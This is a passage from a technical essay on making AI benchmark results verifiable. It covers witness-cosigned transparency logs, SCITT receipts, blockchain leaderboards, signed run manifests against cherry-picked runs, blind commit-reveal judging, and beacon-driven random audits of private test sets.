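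An honest witness won't sign tree heads from both of the operator's trees, because no valid consistency proof leads from one to the other. Suppose there are n witnesses and every reader requires cosignatures from k of them. The two trees then need 2k cosignatures between them, so the number of witnesses that must have signed both is at least

2k − n

With five witnesses and a threshold of three signatures, the operator can get two conflicting trees accepted only if at least one witness cheats by signing both. With a threshold of four, at least three witnesses have to cheat. A threshold of two doesn't prevent this, because the operator could show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more.

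This calculation assumes that the regulator and the customer use the same list of witnesses. If their lists have no witness in common, the operator can maintain both trees indefinitely without any witness misbehaving.

A witness can cosign a tree head without reading the result records, so a cosignature is not evidence that the records are accurate. A new witness's first cosignature is also weak evidence, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare with the current one. But witnessing takes so little computation that a university or a rival developer could do it on a very small computer.

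### SCITT: a log for any signed statement

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general version of this design as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. This version is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote it with software suppliers in mind, and the threats they list include falsified test results. The log can hold any kind of signed statement, including hardware-attested audits.

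For the 82% result, the process would run as follows:

1. The evaluator puts the result record in a signed envelope that also names the issuer and the subject, here the model and the test. SCITT calls this a signed statement.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, the organization that runs the log. The service verifies the signature and checks that the key belongs to an issuer it accepts.
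3. The service applies its registration policy, the published rules on what it will log. A service for evaluation results could reject any record without a test-set digest or whole-number counts.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's signature. Unlike a certificate log, it may not release the receipt before it has registered the statement.

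The service must also log its own policy and apply the version it logged most recently. It has to keep enough information for an auditor to repeat its checks, so it can't quietly relax the rules for a favored evaluator.

A statement can contain the digest of a record instead of the record itself. Outsiders would then see that the evaluator had issued a result for this model, but not the score. They would still have reason to question two different digests for the same subject.

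The subject is a weak point because the issuer chooses it. An evaluator could register the 8,200 record under "acme-large-2026-09-14" and the 8,900 record under "Acme Large, September". A search for one name would then miss the other record. A registration policy could require a fixed form, such as the exact model identifier followed by the test-set digest. Readers should then reject a record whose subject doesn't match its contents.

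SCITT requires that everyone with access sees the same sequence of entries, but lets each service choose how to ensure this. A receipt from a service without witnesses is therefore only as reliable as that service. An evaluator can reduce the risk by registering the same statement with two services and attaching both receipts. If readers require both receipts, the two operators would have to cheat together.

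### What the receipt adds to an offline check

The evaluator adds the receipt to the verification bundle, along with any cosigned tree head. In March 2031 the regulator's machine checks the receipt's inclusion proof as usual, and checks the service's signature with a public key that the regulator brought separately. Birkholz and colleagues say receipts can be verified without online access to the service. Including the proof in the bundle also protects the regulator's privacy, because asking the log for a proof would reveal which result the regulator is checking.

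RFC 9943 allows a reader to check only the receipt and skip the issuer's signature. The regulator should check both, because otherwise it relies on the service having checked the evaluator's signature properly in 2026.

A valid receipt shows that the service accepted this record, but it can't show whether the evaluator registered other records for the same model and test, such as the corrected count of 7,900 from March 2027 or the conflicting 8,900. Checking for those requires a live query to the log.

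An ordinary log can't provide a short proof that a second record doesn't exist, even in response to a live query. Its entries are in order of arrival, so an inclusion proof can show that a record is present, but somebody has to search the whole list to show that another is absent. This is practical for evaluation results, since a log of 100,000 one-kilobyte records takes up 100 megabytes. A colleague with an internet connection could download it in February 2031, together with the latest cosigned tree head, and bring both to the regulator on a USB stick. The regulator's machine would rebuild the root and search the entries, and the result would be valid up to the date of the download.

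Finding two records in the search doesn't prove dishonesty. Under SCITT, an issuer that learns of a problem should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject, so a correction and an equivocation can look alike. Entries may also reach the log in a different order than the evaluator signed them. A corrected record should therefore include a version number, a reference to the record it replaces and the reason for the correction.

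The evaluator can also log its status lists. The regulator and the rival company would then find the same lists, and the log could remain available after the evaluator shuts down.

### Logs and blockchains

A blockchain is also a public list that grows only at the end, but many computers maintain it jointly and follow rules to agree on new entries. An evaluator that records a digest on a large blockchain doesn't have to recruit witnesses. Two proposals from April 2026 move parts of the evaluation itself onto a blockchain.

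*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that forecast real events. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on such events. Before a deadline, each AI agent submits a commitment to a program on the Polygon blockchain. The commitment is a hash of the round number, the agent's forecasts and a 32-byte salt. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and salt, and the program checks that they match the commitment. This keeps agents from copying one another or changing a forecast later.

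Once the outcomes are known, the program scores each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. An agent that gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the betting market gave the same event 60%, the market scores 0.16, and the agent is ahead by 0.12. The program stores probabilities as whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, which avoids the rounding problems of decimal fractions.

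The design is less "trustless" than Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim, because readers still rely on the computers that run Polygon, the process that settles the bets, and a curator that selects the questions and records the market's prices. Anyone can also enter agents under any number of addresses. If a developer enters 20 agents with no real advantage over the market and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks skilled is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent errors.

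The programs are running on Polygon's main network, but the published scores come from a simulation that uses real models' names as labels. The paper's results section explains this, although its introduction says all the numbers come from blockchain records. Even with live scores, reliably detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market would take about 350 forecasts, or 50 rounds, by the paper's calculation.

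*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard for AI models in general. A sponsor commits to an encrypted test set, and model providers register the digests of their models. Both put down deposits. Several independent computers run each question, and auditors mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. The auditors commit to their votes before revealing them, and a verdict needs two-thirds of the votes, weighted by deposit. A blockchain stores the digests, votes and verdicts, while the content stays encrypted elsewhere.

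This protects content from the public better than Foresight Arena does, but the computers running the test still have to read the questions. They also need access to the models, and a company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to give them to strangers. Huang and colleagues describe a design for the leaderboard and report no measurements of one in operation.

The scheme would also record bad marking permanently. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, five human auditors vote on part of an answer, and at least four must be right for the panel to reach the right verdict. A tenth of auditors are malicious, and honest ones err 30% of the time, so each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The paper puts the chance of a right verdict at 84.7%, but its own formula gives about 39%.

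| | Log with witnesses | Foresight Arena | TRUST leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted parties | Enough of the witnesses | Polygon's operators, the bet-settlement process and the curator | The blockchain's operators, the computers running the models and the auditors |
| Cost | One server, and a short proof for each witness to check | About 0.013 POL (Polygon's currency) per agent and round, paid by the organizers | $0.001 to $0.10 per automated check, $1 to $10 per human check |
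| What the public sees | The record, or only its digest | Every revealed forecast | Digests, votes and verdicts |
| What exists | Logs in wide use for web certificates | Working programs, simulated scores | A design |

Foresight Arena suits forecasting because each question is useful only once and nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. The evaluator in the running example wants to reuse a private test, and it signs only a few results a month. A log with witnesses gives it most of the benefit at less cost and with fewer parties to trust. It would also avoid relying on the signatures that Polygon accounts use, ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, which is the kind of cryptography whose security is now in doubt.

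### Conflicts nobody looks for and results nobody logs

A log exposes two conflicting records only if somebody compares them. FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk about a log for software signatures, describes an attacker who holds the signing key and controls both the distribution servers and the log server. The aim was to detect this attack, since a log can't prevent it. If nobody monitors the evaluation log, the 8,200 and 8,900 records can go unnoticed for years, even if they are only a few entries apart. Website owners have an obvious reason to watch for certificates in their own names. For evaluation results, the most likely monitors are rival developers, who would gain from exposing an inflated score, and the owners of the tests.

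The log also has no record of results that the evaluator never submits. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them, and advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A customer who follows this advice won't accept an unlogged 89% that the evaluator shows them privately, but the advice doesn't help with runs the evaluator shows to nobody. An evaluator that registers only the best of five runs will have one result in the log, with a valid receipt and no conflicting entry.

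## Showing that no runs were left out

Registering only the best of several runs pays off even when the runs differ by nothing but luck. Suppose the model's true success rate is 82% and the evaluator, to save money, tests it on 200 questions freshly drawn from a large pool. The score of one run then varies around 82% with a standard deviation of

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

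The best of ten independent runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so an evaluator that publishes only the best of ten reports about 86% on average, 4 points too high. The answers in that run are real, the marks are correct, and the signature is valid. With a hundred runs, the error grows to more than 6 points. With 10,000 questions per run, the best of ten is only about 0.6 points too high, so the problem is worst for small, expensive tests.

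If every run uses the same questions, scores differ only through randomness in the model and its environment, but leaving out the low-scoring runs can still raise the reported result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks without changing anything between runs. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 22.3% but reached 25.2% in its best run, even though its sampling temperature was 0, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

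Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, also points out that trying another configuration takes seconds and pennies and usually leaves no trace in the published work. To test whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, as it does people's, Vaccaro set up one experiment in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the setup, the experiment showed a strong effect, no effect, or the reverse effect.

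Developers have chosen which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes give each model a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only one. It counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The team also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

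Arena, the organization behind the site, replied that the two ratings were within each other's margin of error. They were, but a developer that can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from that margin. Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' larger figures come from a simulation that they describe inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 variants in another.

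Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows testing of several private variants. Arena marks the rating of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones, so this is a sensible remedy for a site with a steady supply of voters, which most evaluators don't have.

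### Listing the runs first

Medicine has dealt with the same problem by registering trials before they start. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is an experiment manifest, a signed list of all the runs that are to take place. For ten runs of the example test, it might look like this:

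```json
{
  "type": "eval-manifest/v1",
  "model": "acme-large-2026-09-14",
  "test_set_sha256": "7c1f…e09a",
  "prompts_sha256": "b35d…4f12",
  "scorer": "exact-match 1.3",
  "runs": ["run-01", "run-02", "…", "run-10"],
  "retries": "only after a lost connection; keep both records",
  "headline": "total correct / total items, all runs"
}
```

Before the first run, the evaluator signs the manifest, gets an outside timestamp for it and enters the manifest in a public log. Each result record then includes the manifest's digest and its own run number. A verifier looks for one record for each run listed in the manifest. If the manifest lists ten runs and all ten records are there, the published results cover every listed run.

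The headline figure is then the average of ten runs, which is an unbiased estimate. With 200 questions per run, its standard deviation is under 0.9 points, so the evaluator gets a more precise score for the money it spent on the other nine runs.

A hash chain over the result records can't replace the manifest. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, points out that the last record in a chain has no successor to hold its hash, so someone can delete it and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. A fixed list of expected records, such as the manifest, shows that the record is missing.

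The manifest should state when a retry is allowed, as well as the number of runs. Otherwise, the evaluator can declare a bad run "failed" and repeat it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting scheme in which evaluators register a reporting plan and keep full logs, including failures and retries. The manifest should also name one model for all the tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

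An evaluator could still sign ten manifests with one run each and later show only the manifest whose run went well. Public logging makes this risky, provided readers reject any manifest without a receipt and search the log for other manifests from the same evaluator on the same model.

### ClaimReceipt: evidence that is enough for a claim

Zhu and Chang built their ClaimReceipt prototype around a signed manifest. They tested it on a simulated hotel market in which AI agents sell rooms to simulated buyers, with or without guardrails on information and conduct. An earlier audit of this simulation had stopped them from publishing an attractive result because the groups with and without guardrails had used different offer formats.

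They divide the evidence for a result into four layers. The right-hand column applies them to the running example.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transport integrity | Exact bytes, sequence numbers, chain links, signatures | Nobody has altered the record of run 3 |
| Semantic evidence | The inputs needed to recompute each claim | The answers, answer key and grader that produce 8,200 |
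| Experiment coverage | The expected runs, matched with the records | All ten runs in the manifest have a record |
| External truth | Facts that no record can establish | The questions measure what buyers care about |

ClaimReceipt handles the first three layers and leaves the fourth outside the system.

For the second layer, Zhu and Chang define when evidence is sufficient. Let τ be everything that happened in one execution, c(τ) the true value of a claim about it, and φ_E(τ) the part that a set of fields E preserves. The fields are sufficient for the claim exactly when

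for all τ₁, τ₂: φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

A record is sufficient for a claim if, whenever two executions leave the same record, the claim is either true of both or false of both. Suppose a record shows only that a room sold for $100. A buyer willing to pay up to $150 gained $50, while a buyer willing to pay up to $110 gained $10. Both sales leave the same record, so it is not sufficient for a claim about how much the buyer gained, however many signatures it has. Sufficiency depends on whether the claim is true, not on what a verifier outputs, so a verifier that always answers "don't know" can't make an empty record sufficient.

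Zhu and Chang applied this test to 12 claims. Eight concern single sales, such as the seller's profit or whether a guardrail was really active. The other four concern the whole experiment:

- Did the seller's incentives work as intended?
- Did the groups differ only in the guardrails?
- Are the results stable across repeated runs?
- Is the accounting complete?

A generic signed receipt, bare outcome figures and full transcripts each determined none of the 12. An opened ClaimReceipt record of a single sale determined six, and the full system with its manifest determined all 12.

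The zero depends heavily on which claims were chosen. Checking them requires hidden information, such as a buyer's private valuation, that ordinary receipts leave out, and a stored figure doesn't count unless a verifier can recompute it. A multiple-choice test is much easier to verify, because the answers, the answer key and the grading rule are enough to recompute the 8,200. The hotel market is probably the better guide for AI agents that negotiate, browse or write software.

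### Three verdicts on old records

The verifier returns one of three verdicts for each claim about an experiment: Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive. Invalid means the evidence contradicts a requirement, for instance because two groups used different formats. Inconclusive means the evidence is missing or too weak. The verifier can also allow a descriptive statement, such as the average profit in these sales, while blocking the claim that guardrails caused a difference.

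Zhu and Chang first ran it on 1,392 records from six past experiments, and it reproduced all five verdicts that people had reached by hand. For the 600 records with scripted sellers, it could replay everything from the seller's policy to the final figures, and every result matched. The other 792 records came from experiments with language models. For those, the replay started from the recorded offer and also matched every time, but it did not test whether a second call to the model would produce the same text.

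In one of these experiments, guardrails appeared to have an effect of +37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verifier returned Inconclusive. A researcher eager for a result might have reported the +37.6 as a finding.

The verifier also gave the expected verdict on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes, such as reordered fields. In one fault, the record omitted an earlier attempt and kept only the retry, and the verifier marked it Invalid. When the record kept both attempts, the retry passed.

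These results mainly show that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Chang concede that, with only five verdicts, a crude program that gives one fixed answer per question could match them. They also wrote the manifests for the old experiments after those experiments were done, so the 1,392 records can't show whether anybody left out a run.

### Thirty runs with a list made in advance

A separate test of 30 new sales addressed omissions. It ran each of 15 buyer profiles once with no guardrails and once with both guardrails, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B.

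1. One key signs the manifest. It lists all 30 pairs, the rules for retries, digests of the prompts and scoring programs, and the planned analysis.
2. The software sends the manifest's digest to OpenTimestamps.
3. A second key signs a ticket for each of the 30 sales before the model produces anything.
4. The runner carries out the sales. Each ends with a signed receipt, whether the buyer accepted or not, and the receipts form a hash chain.
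5. The software encrypts the private details, such as the buyer's valuation, for an auditor with a third key.
6. The verifier matches receipts with tickets and recomputes the claims.

All 30 tickets had a receipt, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones. Zhu and Chang then withheld evidence in two ways.

| Check | Everything supplied | Last receipt missing | Private details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
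| Coverage | Pass | Inconclusive | Pass |
| Same protocol in both groups | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete accounting | Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Descriptive statements | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Without the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, and only the list of tickets showed that one was missing. Without the private details, all eight claims about single sales became inconclusive too. Zhu and Chang had predicted the second result and fixed the digest of their prediction beforehand.

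A missing run leads to Inconclusive rather than Invalid because an outsider cannot tell a crashed disk from a hidden failure. Readers can still calculate how much the missing run could change the average. If nine of ten equally long runs average 83% and the tenth is missing, the average of all ten is between 74.7% and 84.7%.

Signing and recording each sale took only 428 microseconds, or 0.021% of the two seconds the model needed. Each sale took up 9.9 kilobytes, mostly for the encrypted details. At that rate, a test with 10,000 items would need 99 megabytes if every item got its own receipt, but an evaluator that only wants to account for whole runs needs one receipt per run.

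### What the list cannot catch

One operator held all the keys in the 30-run test, so it could have run the sales first, kept the 30 it liked and then signed a manifest to match. The timestamp doesn't rule this out. The OpenTimestamps servers confirmed the manifest five milliseconds before the first ticket, according to Zhu and Chang's own clock. But the Bitcoin proof is accurate to a few hours at best, and all 30 sales needed only about a minute of model time, at two seconds each. Outsiders depend on the operator's records for the order of events within that minute.

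Leaving a day between the manifest and the runs would make the timestamp more useful, but it couldn't show that no earlier runs took place. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that anything kept from the ticketing system can't be detected, and every coverage pass is labeled as applying only to the committed runs. *MemStrata* (2026), a report on a memory system for language models, likewise acknowledges that its hashes and complete accounts of failures don't stop anyone from choosing favorable outcomes outside the testing software.

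An independent record of runs would help show that none were left out. If an outside evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer's usage records show how many questions the evaluator sent, which makes an unreported run hard to deny. When a developer tests its own model, no outside party has such a record unless the developer invites one to observe.

Another approach is to commit to a procedure before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the problem of researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument and adjust its settings until they get the result they want. Under its protocol, the researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterward, so nobody can have secretly tried the settings on that model.

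They tested this on two questions where they knew the right answer. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, which should be zero because such tools were not yet widely available. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, the finding did not recur on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first question and 72.7% for the second. They also registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next release. Six of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model no longer did so on the new one.

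About a quarter of the false findings remained with this method. It also doesn't directly fit the running example, because the evaluator wants to know about one particular model. But an outside evaluator can get much the same effect by publishing its manifest before the developer gives it access to the model.

ClaimReceipt's specification is also incomplete. Zhu and Chang gave it to a language model and asked it to predict the verifier's verdicts on 11 cases. The first attempt ran out of output space. In a second attempt, which departed from the planned procedure, only three predictions matched. The main cause was that the specification never states whether a fault happened before or after the commitment, although the right verdict depends on it. One model's errors are weak evidence, but an evaluator and a regulator who read the same manifest differently will disagree about whether a run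 is missing. Nobody has yet written a second implementation or tried the system outside the hotel market.

### Fixing the marks before the names are known

The scores for a complete set of runs can still be biased, particularly when other AI models assign them. The judges may favor a famous developer, or the evaluator may adjust scores after seeing which model is ahead. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that each judge commit to its score before being told which model wrote the answer.

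1. The judge receives an answer without the name of the model that wrote it.
2. It chooses a score and records a salted commitment to it on a blockchain.
3. Once the commitment is on the blockchain, the answering model's software reveals the model's name.
4. The judge opens the commitment, and a program on the blockchain records the score as verified if it matches.

As in Foresight Arena, the commitments also prevent copying, as long as all the judges commit before anyone reveals a score. This protocol is unrelated to "commit-first judging", in which a judge solves the task itself before looking at the answer. Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that this method inherits the judge's own errors.

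Pardasani and Singh ran a pilot to test whether names sway AI judges. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models served as judges, but none scored its own answers. Each judge was to score the same stored answer twice, once without the author's name and once with it.

On the political and preference questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B an average of 0.94 points more when given that model's name (18 questions, p = 0.004). GPT OSS 120B gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.93 points more (29 questions, p = 0.046). On a smaller group of questions about international competition over computer chips, GLM 5.1 raised its scores for the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points. Pardasani and Singh conclude that the bias is negligible on factual questions and significant on geopolitically sensitive ones.

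The evidence for this is thin. There are 18 pairs of judge and author, and the two main tables report two tests for each pair, one on the factual questions and one on the others, for a total of 36. With no bias, about two tests would have p below 0.05 by chance, and three did, one of them on the factual questions. A standard correction for 36 tests requires p below 0.0014, and none of the tests meets that threshold. Highlighting the largest gaps among many judges overstates the bias, just as reporting the best of ten runs overstates a score.

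The pilot also didn't test the protocol. Pardasani and Singh entered the questions by hand on public web pages and refreshed the page between sessions. They demonstrated the commit-and-reveal steps separately, on a local test blockchain. So they didn't measure whether the protocol makes judges fairer, or how it works when the participants don't trust each other.

Even in full operation, the protocol would show only that the judge fixed its score before the official reveal. The operator could have privately given the judge the author's name, and Pardasani and Singh note that a model might recognize an author by its style. An operator could also enter ten judges, look at their scores and open only the favorable ones. The experiment manifest therefore has to list the judges as well as the runs, allow each judge one commitment per answer, and specify what happens to a score that nobody opens.

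## Random checks on a private test set

Complete runs and honest judges are of little use if the questions are bad. In the running example, outsiders can't see the 10,000 questions, so they can't check them for ambiguity or wrong answers in the key. If the evaluator publishes the questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Wohnig and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 correctly filled in 57% of masked answers from MMLU, a widely used public test, which is well above chance.

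Even unpublished questions leak when evaluators send them to a developer's interface. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models in this way.

As a compromise, the evaluator can reveal a sample of the private questions, but the sample can be misleading if the evaluator picks it. If 500 of the 10,000 questions are bad, the evaluator can pick 100 good ones, and the sample will show no problems with the test.

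### Letting an auditor choose

In TRUCE, a platform for testing models on private questions, the test's owner publishes a commitment to each item, an auditor picks some items at random, and the owner opens those commitments to reveal the items. If fewer than 95% of the items are good, the chance that 100 random picks all pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

Everyone else has to trust the auditor, who could have agreed with the owner beforehand on which questions to pick. The owner could also show the auditor a good set of questions and test models on a worse one. Rajore and colleagues propose preventing this with a zero-knowledge proof, or by running the test and checking the commitment in an isolated area of a processor.

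In the running example, it helps to draw the sample from the per-item records under the signed Merkle root. The opened questions then come from the set that produced the reported 8,200, assuming the evaluator actually gave them to the model.

TRUCE can also hide the questions from the model's owner, and the model from the test's owner, during the evaluation. With cryptography alone, testing Llama 2 7B took 12 seconds per item instead of 0.05, and the two machines exchanged about 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 items. The isolated processor added only about 1% to the running time.

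### Random values that nobody chooses

A randomness beacon can replace the auditor's choice. It publishes random values on a fixed schedule, and each value has to be unpredictable beforehand and easy to check afterward. According to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), NIST's beacon releases 512 random bits every minute. Users can also combine several beacons. The result is random as long as at least one beacon is random and no operator can see the other values before choosing its own.

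NIST runs its beacon alone, so users have to trust NIST. The software drand spreads that trust over the members of the League of Entropy, organizations that run a beacon together. Each member holds a share of one signing key. Every three seconds in the group's "quicknet" network, a large enough group of members jointly signs the number of the current round, and the SHA-256 digest of the signature is the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members can't choose among several.

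Quicknet's signatures depend on an elliptic curve, which is a concern after the announcements of December 2026. Someone who could compute the network's private key from its public key could also compute every future value, because the members sign only the round number. Breaking the key later wouldn't change the values of past rounds.

### NoCherry step by step

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol that combines commitments with this beacon. Suppose the evaluator wants to open 10% of its records on October 2, 2026.

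1. It hashes each of the 10,000 per-item records, then hashes each digest again with a label and a fresh 32-byte salt.
2. It lists the salted digests in a commitment, along with the share to open and the number of the current beacon round. That is round 32,719,212, which is due at 17:10:00. The evaluator signs the commitment at 17:10:01.
3. It sends the commitment to several servers run by independent organizations. Each server checks the signature and notes the arrival time, without seeing any questions.
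4. The servers wait for round 32,719,214, due at 17:10:06.
5. Each server uses the beacon's value and the digest of the commitment to compute which 1,000 records the evaluator must open. It returns a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon's value and the selection.
6. The evaluator releases the 1,000 records and their salts.
7. A verifier checks the signatures and the beacon's value, recomputes the selection, and hashes the opened records. This works offline, even if the servers have shut down.

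The audit fails if the evaluator can't or won't open a selected record. An evaluator that lists digests for questions it hasn't written yet will therefore be caught if one of them is selected.

In step 5, the software uses the random value to shuffle the list and takes the first 1,000 records. NoCherry also has a mode that makes a separate random draw for each record, so the number of opened records varies. This mode suits test authors who register items one at a time.

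The evaluator could show the opened questions only to a regulator instead of publishing them. The regulator would then have to judge their quality on everyone's behalf, but anyone with the receipts could still confirm which records the regulator was meant to see.

### The anchor round

NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, an early draft, had each server use the first beacon value after the commitment arrived. If one server received the commitment at 17:10:02.9 and another at 17:10:03.1, the first would use the value from 17:10:03 and the second the value from 17:10:06, so they would select different records. The evaluator would then have two valid receipts and could show the one with the better sample.

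Karamuk and colleagues measured how often servers use different beacon rounds, testing three local servers with the live beacon. When the commitment reached the last server 1.5 seconds after the first, the servers used different rounds in 30 of 60 trials. With a three-second delay, they did so in all 60. Across all delays, the servers used different rounds in 211 trials, and the samples also differed in 208 of those.

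To fix this, every server has to use the value from two rounds after the anchor round, which is the round number the evaluator signs in step 2. A server rejects any commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due, so in the example the evaluator has until 17:10:05. A late commitment can't use another round instead. The tests included many submissions that were late on purpose. Servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the correct round.

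The short deadline also causes some honest submissions to fail. At first, the evaluator's software took the round number from a public relay, whose "latest" value was often several seconds old, and servers accepted only 70% of immediate submissions. When the software also checked its own clock, servers accepted 97%. Even then, only 126 of 140 trials succeeded at all three servers. These tests ran on a local testbed, so they don't show how well the protocol works with real network delays between distant servers.

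The anchor doesn't stop a dishonest server from backdating. The server could accept a commitment at 17:20, after the random value is public, and sign a receipt dated 17:10:02. The early specification claimed that the beacon limits backdating to about three seconds, but Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that no one can detect backdating from a single receipt. As a defense, they have the verifier name the required servers in advance and demand a receipt from each, so the evaluator can backdate only if all the servers cooperate.

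An evaluator that publishes a few results a month could avoid the rush by using a beacon value from the next day. A timestamp authority, or even OpenTimestamps, could then prove that the commitment came before the beacon value. NoCherry's current format doesn't allow this, although Karamuk and colleagues mention a later round as a way to give submissions more time.

### How many bad items a sample catches

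Suppose k of the n committed items are bad and the beacon selects m of them. The chance of selecting at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no bad item. With a single bad item it equals (n − m)/n, so a 10% sample misses that item with probability 0.9 and catches it with probability 0.1.

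With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, the chance of missing all ten is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

For the 10,000 items of the running example, the chances of catching at least one bad item are:

| Bad items | 100 opened (1%) | 1,000 opened (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.994 | almost 1 |

A small random sample is therefore likely to catch widespread problems but miss rare ones. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the flaw in an opened question, but a non-expert may miss a subtly wrong answer key.

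The same calculation applies to false totals. In a properly built sum tree, a total that is 700 too high makes at least 700 items fail when opened, and a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them.

A larger sample uses up more of the test, since the evaluator should retire any question it has published. Five independent 10% samples from the same set would expose about 41% of it. For the evaluator in the example, opening 100 questions looks like a better default than opening 1,000, unless a few bad items could do serious harm.

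### Drawing again until the sample looks good

A dishonest evaluator can register the same records several times. If it changes their order, replaces the salts or adds a dummy item each time, the commitment's digest changes and the beacon selects a different sample. The evaluator can then publish only the receipt whose sample avoids the bad items. The anchor round doesn't prevent this, because all the versions can share the same round.

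If one draw catches the evaluator with probability P, then with g hidden draws it escapes with probability

1 − P^g

If ten of 1,000 items are bad, a 10% sample includes at least one of them with probability P = 0.653. The evaluator's chance of escaping detection is 0.35 with one draw, but rises to 1 − 0.653⁵, or 0.88, if the evaluator can draw five samples and choose which to use. With fifty bad items, five draws raise the chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

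Repeated draws also weaken penalties. Suppose the evaluator gains a fixed amount by hiding one bad item, and a 10% sample is the only check. A penalty of nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable if there is one draw. With five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry lets each commitment carry a name made up of the evaluator's public key, a label for the series of audits and a number. A server accepts only one commitment under each name. The regulator fixes the name and the required servers in advance, so only one commitment can collect all the receipts if at least one of those servers is honest.

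The evaluator could still abandon a bad draw. At 17:10:06 it knows which questions it would have to open, and the regulator hasn't seen any receipts yet. The evaluator could say that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. That excuse would be believable because some submissions did fail in the tests.

So after the draw, the regulator asks every required server for its signed list of commitments under the evaluator's key. If any server lists a commitment under the agreed name, the evaluator has to complete that one. The regulator allows a new name only if all the servers answer and none lists the old one. This query is the only online step, and the regulator can't delay it long because servers delete old commitments. Under the early specification, they kept them for one month by default.

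Under this rule, an honest evaluator fails the audit if even one server has a real fault. The rule also depends on the regulator knowing who holds each key, because anyone can create more keys and register the same questions under each. A server might also omit entries from its list. A public log of all registrations would make omissions easier to detect, and Karamuk and colleagues list it as future work. An evaluator that already logs its result records could use the logged Merkle root to draw the sample, and any extra draws would then appear as extra log entries.

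### Costs at 100,000 items, and a Merkle version

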